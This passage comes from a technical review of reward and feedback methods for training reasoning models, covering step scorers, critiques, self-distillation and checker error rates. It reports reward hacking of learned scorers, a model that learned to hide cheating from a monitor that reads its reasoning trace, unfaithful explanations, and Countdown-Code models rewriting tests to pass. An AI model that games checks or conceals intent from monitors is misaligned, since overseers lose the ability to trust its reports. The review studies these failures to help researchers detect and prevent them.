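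A test on stored solutions would have understated how much style mattered. Before the training runs, the researchers rephrased a large set of existing solutions and scored them with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the Qwen model. Most scores changed by less than 0.1. The Qwen model had a more obvious fault, in that it usually still gave a solution a high score when the researchers paired it with an unrelated question. For example, they put a calculation about a man's walk to work under a question about the length of a rope. The Skywork model gave mismatched solutions lower scores.

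Other tests find different weaknesses in the same scorers. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, altered 4,687 reasoning chains in ways that left their correctness labels unchanged. Of the five models tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most vulnerable to inflated step scores, with an inflation rate of 47.6%. A scorer that passes one robustness test can evidently fail another, and training gives the policy many chances to find the weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, a process reward model that was held fixed became less accurate as the policy changed during training.

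### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

A more cautious approach keeps the final-answer check as the main reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model only when all the rollouts for a problem are wrong, a case in which GRPO learns nothing from the answer check. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all the rollouts were wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the share was 82.9% before and 78.2% after.

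When the scorer does come in, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the solution:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k \qquad\qquad A_j = \frac{c_j - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, $S$ is the number of steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over every step of every rollout in the group. If a policy writes a phrase that adds the same amount to every $c_j$ in the group, the advantages don't change, so the increase doesn't reinforce the phrase.

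Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to each of the first three steps of the solution that went wrong at step 4, and 0.1 to each of the other seven. Then $c_1$ is 3.4, $c_3$ is 1.6 and $c_4$ is 0.7. If the other rollouts are similar, the mean is about 1.0, so the first three steps get positive advantages and the rest get negative ones.

The sum also tends to give early steps higher values regardless of quality, because more steps follow them. If every step of every ten-step rollout scored 0.9, steps 6 to 10 would still receive negative advantages. Long solutions gain too, because they have more steps to add up.

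Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The averages below are simple means of their scores:

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Final-answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6 | not tested |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0 | 40.9 |
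| The same, but only when every rollout fails | 26.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate without its restriction | 21.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

When step scores replaced the answer check, the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% with GRPO. The larger model lost only about a point on average. Together with the collapse of Tiwari and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this suggests that weak policies are more likely to exploit flaws in a scorer than to earn high scores by reasoning well, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

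The paper reports that VeriGate improves accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures are averages of relative gains, which small benchmarks can inflate. On AIME, for example, the larger model went from two correct answers out of 30 to three, which counts as a 50% improvement. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

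Most of the benefit comes from the restriction. With it, even the crude product of step scores reached 26.7 on the smaller model, and VeriGate's more detailed credit for each step added about one point. Dr. GRPO did nearly as well without step scores. The results are good evidence for not using a learned scorer on problems where the answer check already works, but weak evidence that step scores add much once that restriction is in place.

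VeriGate uses the scorer only for problems that the policy cannot solve. These tend to be hard, and the scorer may be less reliable on them. In Agrawal and colleagues' plots, it separates right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores.

They also tested whether the improvement was specific to the scorer used in training. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 with that scorer but only 0.03 with a separate one, Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first policy had clearly learned to score well with one scorer. Both policies solved under 2% of these problems, so VeriGate's higher score with Math-Shepherd's scorer did not come with more correct answers there.

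### Flawed traces can still teach

Results on GSM8K show that a model can learn from reasoning traces that contain invalid steps. Uesato and colleagues prompted their 70-billion-parameter model with five worked examples, then trained it on all of its own solutions that reached the correct final answer. They acknowledge that many of the early solutions contained wrong steps. With majority voting, the rate of wrong final answers fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of the model trained to imitate human solutions.

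Training on flawed traces taught the model to get answers right more often, but 19.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated people.

The OpenThoughts filtering experiments also suggest this, since removing traces with unverified answers did not improve the trained model. Li and colleagues also cite a study, *Structure Trumps Size*, in which the structure of the data could matter more than its cleanliness or size. A trace with one wrong sum may still show how to break a problem into parts, check a result or try another method, and a model that imitates it can learn those habits along with the mistake.

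The value of step labels depends on what the trained model is for. If only the final answer matters, a developer can tolerate many bad steps. A tutoring system needs every step to be right because students will read the steps, and a rule that checks only final answers would miss bad steps that lead to a correct answer.

### What a written trace may leave out

Step labels are judgments of the text a model writes, which may not be what determined its answer. Li and colleagues call a visible trace suggestive evidence, but not proof, of how a model reached its answer. They cite Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues, who found that traces can omit the real cause of an answer or justify a choice that something else had shaped.

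In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues used prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave plausible reasons for (A) without mentioning the pattern. Someone labelling those steps could find a false premise, but could not tell from the written steps that the position of the option had influenced the answer.

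A process reward model scores only the text of a trace, so a high score can't show that the trace is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the written steps. *VeriGate* claims that its training yields more faithful reasoning, but higher scores from a second scorer suggest only that the written steps are more valid.

Rewarding or penalising the trace can also make it less informative. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a model that cheated on programming tasks and whose trace often revealed its intention to cheat. They added a monitor that read the trace and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to produce traces that didn't reveal the intention, so the monitor no longer detected it. The researchers advise developers against applying such pressure directly to the trace.

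Labeling steps for valid arithmetic probably puts less pressure on a model to hide a motive than penalizing it for stating one. But the labels still reward how the trace looks to a scorer, and Tiwari and colleagues' policies learned to satisfy scorers without solving the problems. A developer who wants to monitor a model through its traces therefore has a reason to reward only the answer or the final state, and to use step labels for choosing among finished solutions or finding faults afterwards.

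## Written explanations of what went wrong

A step label can mark where a solution went wrong, but not why. Suppose a policy has to find every number $x$ for which $x^2 - 3x = 2x - 6$, and it writes:

1. The left side equals $x(x-3)$.
2. The right side equals $2(x-3)$.
3. So $x(x-3) = 2(x-3)$.
4. Dividing both sides by $x-3$ gives the answer, $x = 2$.

The policy has lost a solution, because $x = 3$ also works (both sides are then 0). Here are three forms of feedback on the attempt:

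| Feedback | Place of the error | Kind of error | Direction for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | No | No | No |
| "Step 4 is wrong" | Yes | No | No |
| "Step 4 divides by a quantity that may be zero" | Yes | Yes | Treat the case $x - 3 = 0$ separately |

None of the three reveals the missing answer, 3. Many critiques that researchers use for training do reveal the answer, which makes the results harder to interpret.

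Responses with different flaws can get the same score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct but redundant response and a compact one full of typos, which might both score 0.8.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) estimates how much a written explanation can reduce the search for a correct solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one sequence is right. With only a 0 or 1 for the whole attempt, a learner may have to try all $4^{10}$ sequences, about a million. If the feedback locates the first error, the learner can fix one step at a time and needs at most about 40 attempts. If it also supplies the correct step, about 10 are enough. The calculation assumes that the learner guesses blindly and the feedback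 is always right. A trained model guesses much better, so the real saving is probably far smaller.

### From text to a training update

A policy can learn from a critique by revising its solution and then learning from the revision. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, the policy writes seven solutions to a problem. If all seven are wrong, a critic comments on them and the policy revises them. The method then adds one revision to the group of seven original solutions, choosing a correct revision if there is one.

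In that case the group has seven rewards of 0 and one of 1, with a mean of 0.125. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each original solution gets −0.125. Without the revision, every reward would be 0, so every advantage would also be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The update treats the revision as a response to the question alone, so the policy learns to write it without seeing a critique.

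A revision often contains words that the policy would rarely have written on its own. Critique-GRPO therefore gives more weight to unlikely tokens in revisions. A token that the policy gives a 10% probability counts nearly three times as much as one it gives 90%.

Luo and colleagues instead put the feedback in the prompt. They collect responses with comments on them, and train the policy to reproduce each response when it sees the question and the comment. Afterwards, a user adds the comment that they would like the response to earn, such as "correct and complete". If training works perfectly, the probability of a response $o$ to a question $x$ given praise $c^+$ is

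$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $p(c^+ \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the critic praises the response. Suppose the policy divides by $x-3$ in 80% of its attempts and solves the equation correctly in 20%, and the critic praises 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so a request for praised work raises the share of correct solutions from 20% to 69%. In a second stage, the policy generates responses under such requests, receives new comments and trains on those.

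Luo and colleagues report that this method matched or beat both filtering and GRPO in pilot experiments. They also claim that it avoids the risk of reward hacking because it never turns comments into scores. Their own derivation gives reason to doubt this, because it shows that the formula solves a reward problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the critic praises the response. If the critic overlooked the faulty division half the time, a model asked for a response that earns praise would include that error 69% of the time.

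A third approach, self-distillation, trains the policy to match what it would write if it had seen the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version called SDPO. The same model plays both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt includes the feedback $c$. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give the resulting advantage of each token $y_t$:

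$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the policy begins step 4 with "Dividing" 60% of the time, but only 5% of the time when its context includes feedback that the divisor may be zero, that token gets an advantage of log(0.05/0.6) = −2.48. If the feedback raises the probability of a token in step 2 from 70% to 90%, that token gets +0.25. The update makes the faulty step less likely and the valid one more likely, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage.

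*MulFeRL* (2026) notes that SDPO needs no second attempt because it rescores the tokens of the original one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) samples a second attempt after the feedback and trains the policy to produce that attempt on the first try.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that existing self-distillation methods do not guarantee that each update improves the reward, and that comparing token by token can miss the delayed effects of an early decision. For example, a policy might choose a method in its first sentence that looks harmless but causes problems only ten steps later. The paper proposes DistIL, a method that accounts for later consequences when assigning credit to each token.

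### Problems never solved in four attempts

Zhang and colleagues tested what different kinds of feedback can do for problems that reward training had left unsolved. They trained three models with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems, took the best version of each and sampled four solutions per problem. They then selected the problems on which all four were wrong and had the model revise its attempts after one of three kinds of feedback:

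- a bare verdict, "The generated solution is incorrect";
- the same verdict with the correct final answer;
- a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o.

The last three columns show the share of these unsolved problems for which at least one revision reached the right answer.

| Model | Problems unsolved in four attempts | Bare verdict | Verdict and answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
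| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

The bare verdict is a useful control because it gives the model another attempt but almost no information. A second try accounts for only a small part of the critique's effect on the first two models. The result in the last row is less certain because it rests on only about 150 problems (3.8% of 4,000), of which the model solved 30 with the critique and 13 with the bare verdict.

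Revealing the final answer made almost no difference. The models could have succeeded by copying it, but only 2% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's revisions in that condition were correct.

However, the critiques did more than describe the error. GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it wrote them, and the example that Zhang and colleagues print also gives the correct method and the answer. The test therefore shows that a stronger model's critique, with its method and answer, helps far more than an answer alone, but not how much of that help came from locating the error.

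The same example shows that a correct final answer can be misleading. A sphere fits exactly inside a cone, and its surface area equals the area of the cone's base. The task is to find the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip, and the correct answer is 7/25. The policy's first attempt used a false relation between the cone's height and the two radii, and arrived at 0. Its revision used the same relation and again found that the tangent of half the angle is 1, but then put 3/4 instead of 1 into the last formula, which gave 7/25 instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful revision because the answer matches, but training on it would reward the policy for working backwards from an answer it had been shown. A rule checked only the final answers, so it is unknown how often this happened.

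### Explanation, answer, teacher or computation

Once critiques become part of training, the gaps between the kinds of feedback shrink. Zhang and colleagues averaged the trained models' scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, bare verdict | 44.6 | 66.0 |
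| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Dr. GRPO is the fairer baseline because Critique-GRPO adopts its changes to the update. The full method scored 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO on the first model and 3.8 points higher on the second. The verdict alone accounted for 2.0 and 1.6 of those points, or a little over 40%. Adding the answer contributed less than a point, and adding the critique contributed about two more.

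Extra computation is part of that first 40%. When every solution to a problem fails, Critique-GRPO samples up to seven revisions, for a total of up to 14 responses, while GRPO samples eight. The reported increase in GPU time is modest, from 240 to 245 GPU-hours for the smaller model and from 296 to 315 for the larger one. These figures presumably exclude the computation for GPT-4o, which ran elsewhere.

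The extra weight on unlikely tokens also matters. With critiques but without this weighting or the preference for correct revisions, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 43.3, only 0.6 points more than with Dr. GRPO. The preference for correct revisions added 0.7 points, and the weighting added 3.1. The weighting applies only to revisions, so it may still depend on the critiques. Because the ablation added these parts one after another, it doesn't show how much each would do alone.

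Most of the gain also comes from one small benchmark, AMC 2023, where each problem is worth 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 62.5% on it with critiques and 40.0% with Dr. GRPO, a difference of nine problems that accounts for almost two thirds of the average gain. The advantage also appeared in a model outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 29.9 with critiques and 24.8 with GRPO.

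The strength of the critic seems to matter less than one might expect. When Qwen3-8B was given the answers and wrote its own critiques, it averaged 68.1, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 48.0 with critiques from DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 47.1 with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o's critiques were lengthened from 680 tokens to about 2,080, the average fell from 47.1 to 46.0.

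Access to the answer mattered more. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.1 when it judged and criticised its own work without a reference, about the same as with only a verdict. The model's own judgments also determined the rewards in that run, so the drop from 68.1 could be due to weaker critiques or less reliable rewards.

Kara and Ersoy come closer to separating an explanation from the solution it contains. They used self-distillation to train Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard problems. In one condition, they gave the teacher a complete reference solution. In another, they gave it a critique by QwQ-32B, which repeated the policy's correct steps, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there to the answer. Both gave the teacher a full solution, but only the critique followed the policy's own reasoning.

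| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation, critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

In the attempts that Kara and Ersoy examined, using a reference solution lowered the advantages of nearly all tokens, including those of a fully correct solution, probably because a reference differs from the policy's attempt even where both are right. A written critique kept the advantages positive up to the error and made them sharply negative after it.

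The wording of the critique affected this pattern. When QwQ-32B wrote that the solution was correct without repeating it, the teacher shifted towards other phrasings and the correct tokens got negative advantages. When QwQ-32B quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the quotation, so the wrong tokens got positive advantages. Training on such a critique could therefore reinforce the mistake, even if the critique would help a human reader.

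This evidence is weak because the test set had only 30 problems. The difference between 86.7% and 90.0% is one problem, and the difference in majority answers is four. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best saved model separately for each measure on those same problems, which tends to inflate the scores. The comparison with GRPO is also flawed because the teacher ran in Qwen3's thinking mode and the student did not. Some of the improvement may come from teaching the student to produce that mode's output, regardless of the feedback.

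A cleaner test of the explanation would pair each failed attempt with a critique written for a different failed attempt at the same problem. The mismatched critique would reveal the same answer and much the same method, but it would identify the wrong error. If mismatched critiques worked as well as matching ones, locating the error would have contributed little.

### Which explanations a developer can confirm

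An explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right, and developers can check some kinds more easily than others:

| Explanation | What a developer can confirm | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error or test output | The failure, by running the program again | The cause, and whether the test itself is right |
| Critique written with a reference | The verdict, by comparing it with the reference | The error it names and the reason it gives |
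| Critique without a reference | Nothing, unless someone checks the work | The verdict and the explanation |

For example, anyone can reproduce the test failure in the earlier program that counted 25 as a prime, but the test's output gives only the wrong total, so the policy still has to find the cause.

The critiques in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments belong in the second row. In the test on unsolved problems, GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's wrong attempts, even though its prompt included the answer. The researchers kept a critique only if its final verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", agreed with a rule-based check. Training deteriorated when they reversed the verdicts, so the verdicts have to be right. Neither the filter nor that experiment tests whether the explanations are right.

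The critique of the cone problem reached the right verdict, "incorrect", and passed the filter, but its explanation was faulty. It identified the false relation but objected that the relation ignored the condition about equal areas. The relation is false for any sphere that fits inside a cone, because it uses the cone's height instead of the length of the sloping side. The critique also objected to a later substitution that was valid.

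DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, is a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it, and rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores. The verifier could still earn that reward with invented faults if its score was right. DeepSeek therefore added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The result of this check also counts toward the verifier's reward.

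For the equation at the start of this section, the reported division by zero would pass the second check, since $x-3$ is zero when $x$ is 3. A verifier that gave the same low score but reported an error in the factoring in step 2 would fail, because that step is valid. The second check only examines faults that the verifier reported, so training relies on the experts' scores to catch any it missed. A language model performs the second check, so the check is itself a judge and could make the same mistakes as the verifier.

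### Explanations compared with question-answer pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained models by imitation on several kinds of data, which allows a direct comparison with ordinary question-answer pairs. The figures are averages over the same eight benchmarks.

| What the model imitated | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Expert solutions | 33.0 | 56.3 |
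| Its own correct solutions | 34.3 | 54.8 |
| Critiques | 34.8 | 54.2 |
| Correct revisions after critiques | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Its own correct solutions and such revisions | 35.7 | 55.8 |

Learning to write critiques helped the first model more than learning from expert solutions did, but helped the second model less. Revisions did better than expert solutions for both models, by 2.2 and 3.2 points. One possible reason is that a revision stays closer to what the policy would write anyway, like the critiques in Kara and Ersoy's experiment.

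But Dr. GRPO, which needs only questions and stored answers, reached 42.7 and 64.5, well above every kind of imitation in the table. How a developer used the data therefore mattered more here than whether the data contained explanations. Reward training can use more computation than imitation, so this comparison does not hold computation equal.

When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of question-answer pairs in reward training from 4,000 to 32,000, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still levelled off at 45% to 46% on their validation problems. Adding revisions and critiques to 4,000 problems raised its benchmark scores, which suggests that explanations can help when more question-answer pairs no longer do.

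The best results with explanations depended on question-answer pairs. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B received the stored answer or solution before writing critiques, and Critique-GRPO rewarded revisions based on stored answers. The experiments therefore support adding explanations to question-answer pairs, but they are weak evidence that explanations can replace stored answers on unsolved problems.

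## Measuring a check and recording it with the data

Critiques, rewards and filters all depend on a checker, so a developer needs to know how often the checker is wrong. Measuring this takes a few hundred labelled attempts.

### Estimating the two error rates

Suppose a developer samples one attempt from the policy at each of 400 problems and runs the checker on all of them. People then label each attempt without seeing the checker's verdict:

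| Label | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 4/200 = 2%, and the estimated false-negative rate is 20/200 = 10%. Gupta and Joshi recommend an interval for such estimates but give no formula. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. For a rate $\hat p$ observed in $m$ cases, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

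with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives 0.8% to 5.0% for false positives and 6.6% to 14.9% for false negatives. Even if the checker had accepted none of the 200 wrong attempts, a rate of up to 1.9% would still be plausible.

Labelling mistakes matter most when the checker is rarely wrong. If the labellers mark two correct attempts as wrong and the checker accepts both, a checker with four false positives will appear to have six. A second person should therefore review every case where the label and the checker disagree.

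The sample should also cover many problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. With that correlation, eight rollouts on each of 50 problems contain about as much information as 400/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 85, independent rollouts.

The attempts should come from the policy itself, because another model may write its answers differently. The policy's own answers may also change during training, so Gupta and Joshi want the rates measured at both the start and the end. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy quickly learned to exploit the checker that accepted approximate answers, so an initial measurement would soon have been useless. Gupta and Joshi still call such drift in the rates a hypothesis for checkers with a reference answer, because their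 main evidence comes from a checker without one.

That checker's errors also depended on difficulty. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. An average error rate over all problems can therefore be badly wrong for the hard ones.

### How many accepted examples are correct

A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted attempts are correct. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the checker has a false-positive rate $f$ and a false-negative rate $n$, the correct share of accepted attempts is

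$$\frac{p(1-n)}{p(1-n) + (1-p)f}$$

Here are the results for the checker above, which accepts 2% of wrong attempts and 90% of correct ones, on 10,000 attempts:

| Policy's success rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Correct share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but on hard problems there are so many wrong attempts that 2% of them can outnumber the correct ones.

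This share is also sensitive to the uncertainty in $f$. At a success rate of 5%, the interval of 0.8% to 5.0% for $f$ means that between 49% and 86% of accepted attempts could be correct. Labeling accepted attempts on hard problems directly is more efficient. If 140 out of 200 are correct, the interval for the share is 63% to 76%.

The share of correct traces in the training data also depends on how a developer selects traces for imitation. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of problems from the three rows, with the same number of attempts at each. If the developer keeps every accepted trace, 91% of the kept traces are correct, because most of them come from the easier problems. If the developer keeps one accepted trace per problem to stop easy problems from dominating, only 66% are correct. Balancing a dataset towards hard problems therefore requires a stricter check.

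On the hardest problems, removing false negatives barely raises the share of accepted attempts that are correct. With $p$ at 1%, accepting every correct attempt would raise that share from 31% to only 34%, while cutting false positives from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%. A hybrid checker that recovers correct answers but accepts a few more wrong ones may therefore work well as a reward on ordinary problems but poorly as a filter for hard ones.

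Even so, the filter raises the share of correct traces from 1% to 31%, which can help a policy that imitates its own accepted attempts. A stronger student that already solves half of these problems would be imitating traces that are wrong more often than its own. The OpenThoughts experiments suggested that models can still learn useful habits from wrong traces, but a developer should know how many of the accepted traces are wrong.

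### Difficulty depends on the model and the sampling

The success rate $p$ depends on the model and its settings as well as the problem. A small model might solve the prime problem in three of eight attempts and a larger one in all eight, and either might fail if a token limit cut off its reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore want difficulty published as a dated estimate for a particular model, together with the checker, the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The number of attempts matters because three successes in eight are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 69%.

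*DAPO* (2025) measures difficulty during training and keeps only problems that the model solves in some but not all of 16 attempts. With this filter added to the paper's other changes, Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50.

DAPO can drop problems that the policy sometimes solves. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all attempts fail in 85% of groups of 16, but in 53% of groups of 64. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, so it gives harder problems more attempts.

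The checker's errors also affect which problems DAPO's filter keeps. If the policy never solves a problem and the checker accepts 2% of wrong attempts at random, 28% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one that passes. In those cases DAPO would keep the problem, and training would reinforce only wrong attempts.

The Skywork-OR1 project estimates how difficult problems are for variants of its open reasoning model, according to Li and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it among the projects that filter problems by difficulty both before and during training. Estimates made before training go out of date, since a problem the policy solves 30% of the time at first may soon become trivial.

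The evidence is mixed on which filter works best. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), filtering once before training improved on plain GRPO by at most 2.1%, and filtering throughout training did consistently better. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's filter limited further improvement after accuracy peaked at about step 75 and added substantial computation. Publishing the pass rate lets others apply their own thresholds, whichever filter works best.

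### What a student inherits from its generator

Li and colleagues note that a model that imitates another model's traces learns not only its answers but also how it breaks down problems, formats its output, uses tools, expresses uncertainty and decides when to stop. They also warn that synthetic data can become less varied from one generation to the next, reveal private details or contaminate benchmarks through search tools. For example, a generator with web access might find a benchmark's published answers and copy them into its traces. A student model trained on those traces would score well on that benchmark without learning to solve its problems.

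The student can also inherit errors from a generator that is good overall. Xu and Zhang give the example of an expert model that corrects a student's chemistry calculation but describes the wrong reaction mechanism. Their method lets an expert teach only on criteria where its answer scores higher than the student's. Removing this condition lowered the average score on three scientific benchmarks from 55.0% to 50.6%, below the 53.0% from reward training without an expert.

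A student model may inherit traits from its teacher that are not visible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove any response that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's. A filter that looks for mentions of the animal could not have prevented this, because the student's training data contained only numbers.

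Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. When the animal was "wolf" and the student saw the same prompt in training and testing, it named the wolf in 50.4% of responses at the most favourable LoRA setting, compared with 8.9% before training. It did so in 12.9% of responses when the prompt was empty at test time.

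These experiments used small open models, whereas Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. These findings are therefore a reason to record which model wrote the data and under what instructions, but they are weak evidence that ordinary reasoning traces carry hidden traits.

The evidence for inherited cheating is stronger. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate exact check, which training never uses, shows which it did.

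The researchers collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned other models on the traces and then trained them with GRPO, using the editable test as the main reward.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reward training without first imitating the traces. Gupta and Joshi count two more among the six that did imitate them first. These two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began cheating within 100 steps and cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak. The same data affected other models less. Two smaller models cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

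The way Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated also suggests that it learned to cheat from o4-mini's traces. It almost always rewrote the test, which is one of the tricks in those traces. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat from reward training alone changed the puzzle's target instead.

This dataset scores very well on the measure in the earlier table, with 98.8% of accepted traces correct. But if the total was exactly 16,000 and the 401 rejected traces were all wrong, the test accepted about 187 of 588 wrong attempts, a false-positive rate of 32%. Most accepted traces were correct only because o4-mini usually solved the puzzle. Every accepted error also showed a way to fool the checker, which reward training could reinforce.

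When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating traces before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reward training. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. This filter needs an exact check, but only once per stored trace. Penalising cheating during training also preserved much of the model's ability, and it required only a program that detected changes to the files, since every cheat in this task changes them.

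*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. Training on the editable test alone soon led to cheating, but adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating rare. Mostly honest demonstrations can therefore help if training uses them to discourage unusual behaviour, though the paper does not claim this will always work.

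### A filled-in record

Li and colleagues list what a dataset should disclose, and Gupta and Joshi list what a study should report about its checker. The record below combines the two lists for one correct attempt at the prime problem. The names, dates and most of the measurements are invented.

| Field | Entry | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and source | "Find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20", from a public course | Li and colleagues |
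| Reference | 77, which a second person recalculated | Gupta and Joshi |
| Behaviour | The full trace, ending with 77 in a box | Li and colleagues |
| Generator | Model A, version 2, with its system prompt, temperature 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens | Li and colleagues |
| Checker | Answer matcher, version 1.3, which reads the last box and compares integers | Both |
| Verdict | Accepted | Both |
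| Error rates at the start | 2% false positives (0.8% to 5.0%), 10% false negatives (6.6% to 14.9%), from 400 attempts by Model A | Gupta and Joshi |
| Error rates at the end | 6% false positives (3.2% to 11.0%), 6% false negatives (3.7% to 9.7%), from 400 attempts by the trained model | Gupta and Joshi |
| Other failures | No verdict on 1% of attempts | Gupta and Joshi |
| Difficulty | Model A passed 3 of 8 attempts on 1 October 2026, with the settings above | Li and colleagues |
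| Filter | Kept because the checker accepted it and rejected at least one other attempt | Li and colleagues |
| Split and leakage | Training set, with no match in three named benchmarks | Li and colleagues |
| Lineage | Model A imitated traces from Model B, and a stricter check of those traces found no cheating | Both |

The first row of error rates shows no sign of a problem on its own. Together, the two rows suggest that the policy has learned the expected format but has also found answers that the checker wrongly accepts. The rows' intervals overlap, so the developer should label more attempts before drawing that conclusion.

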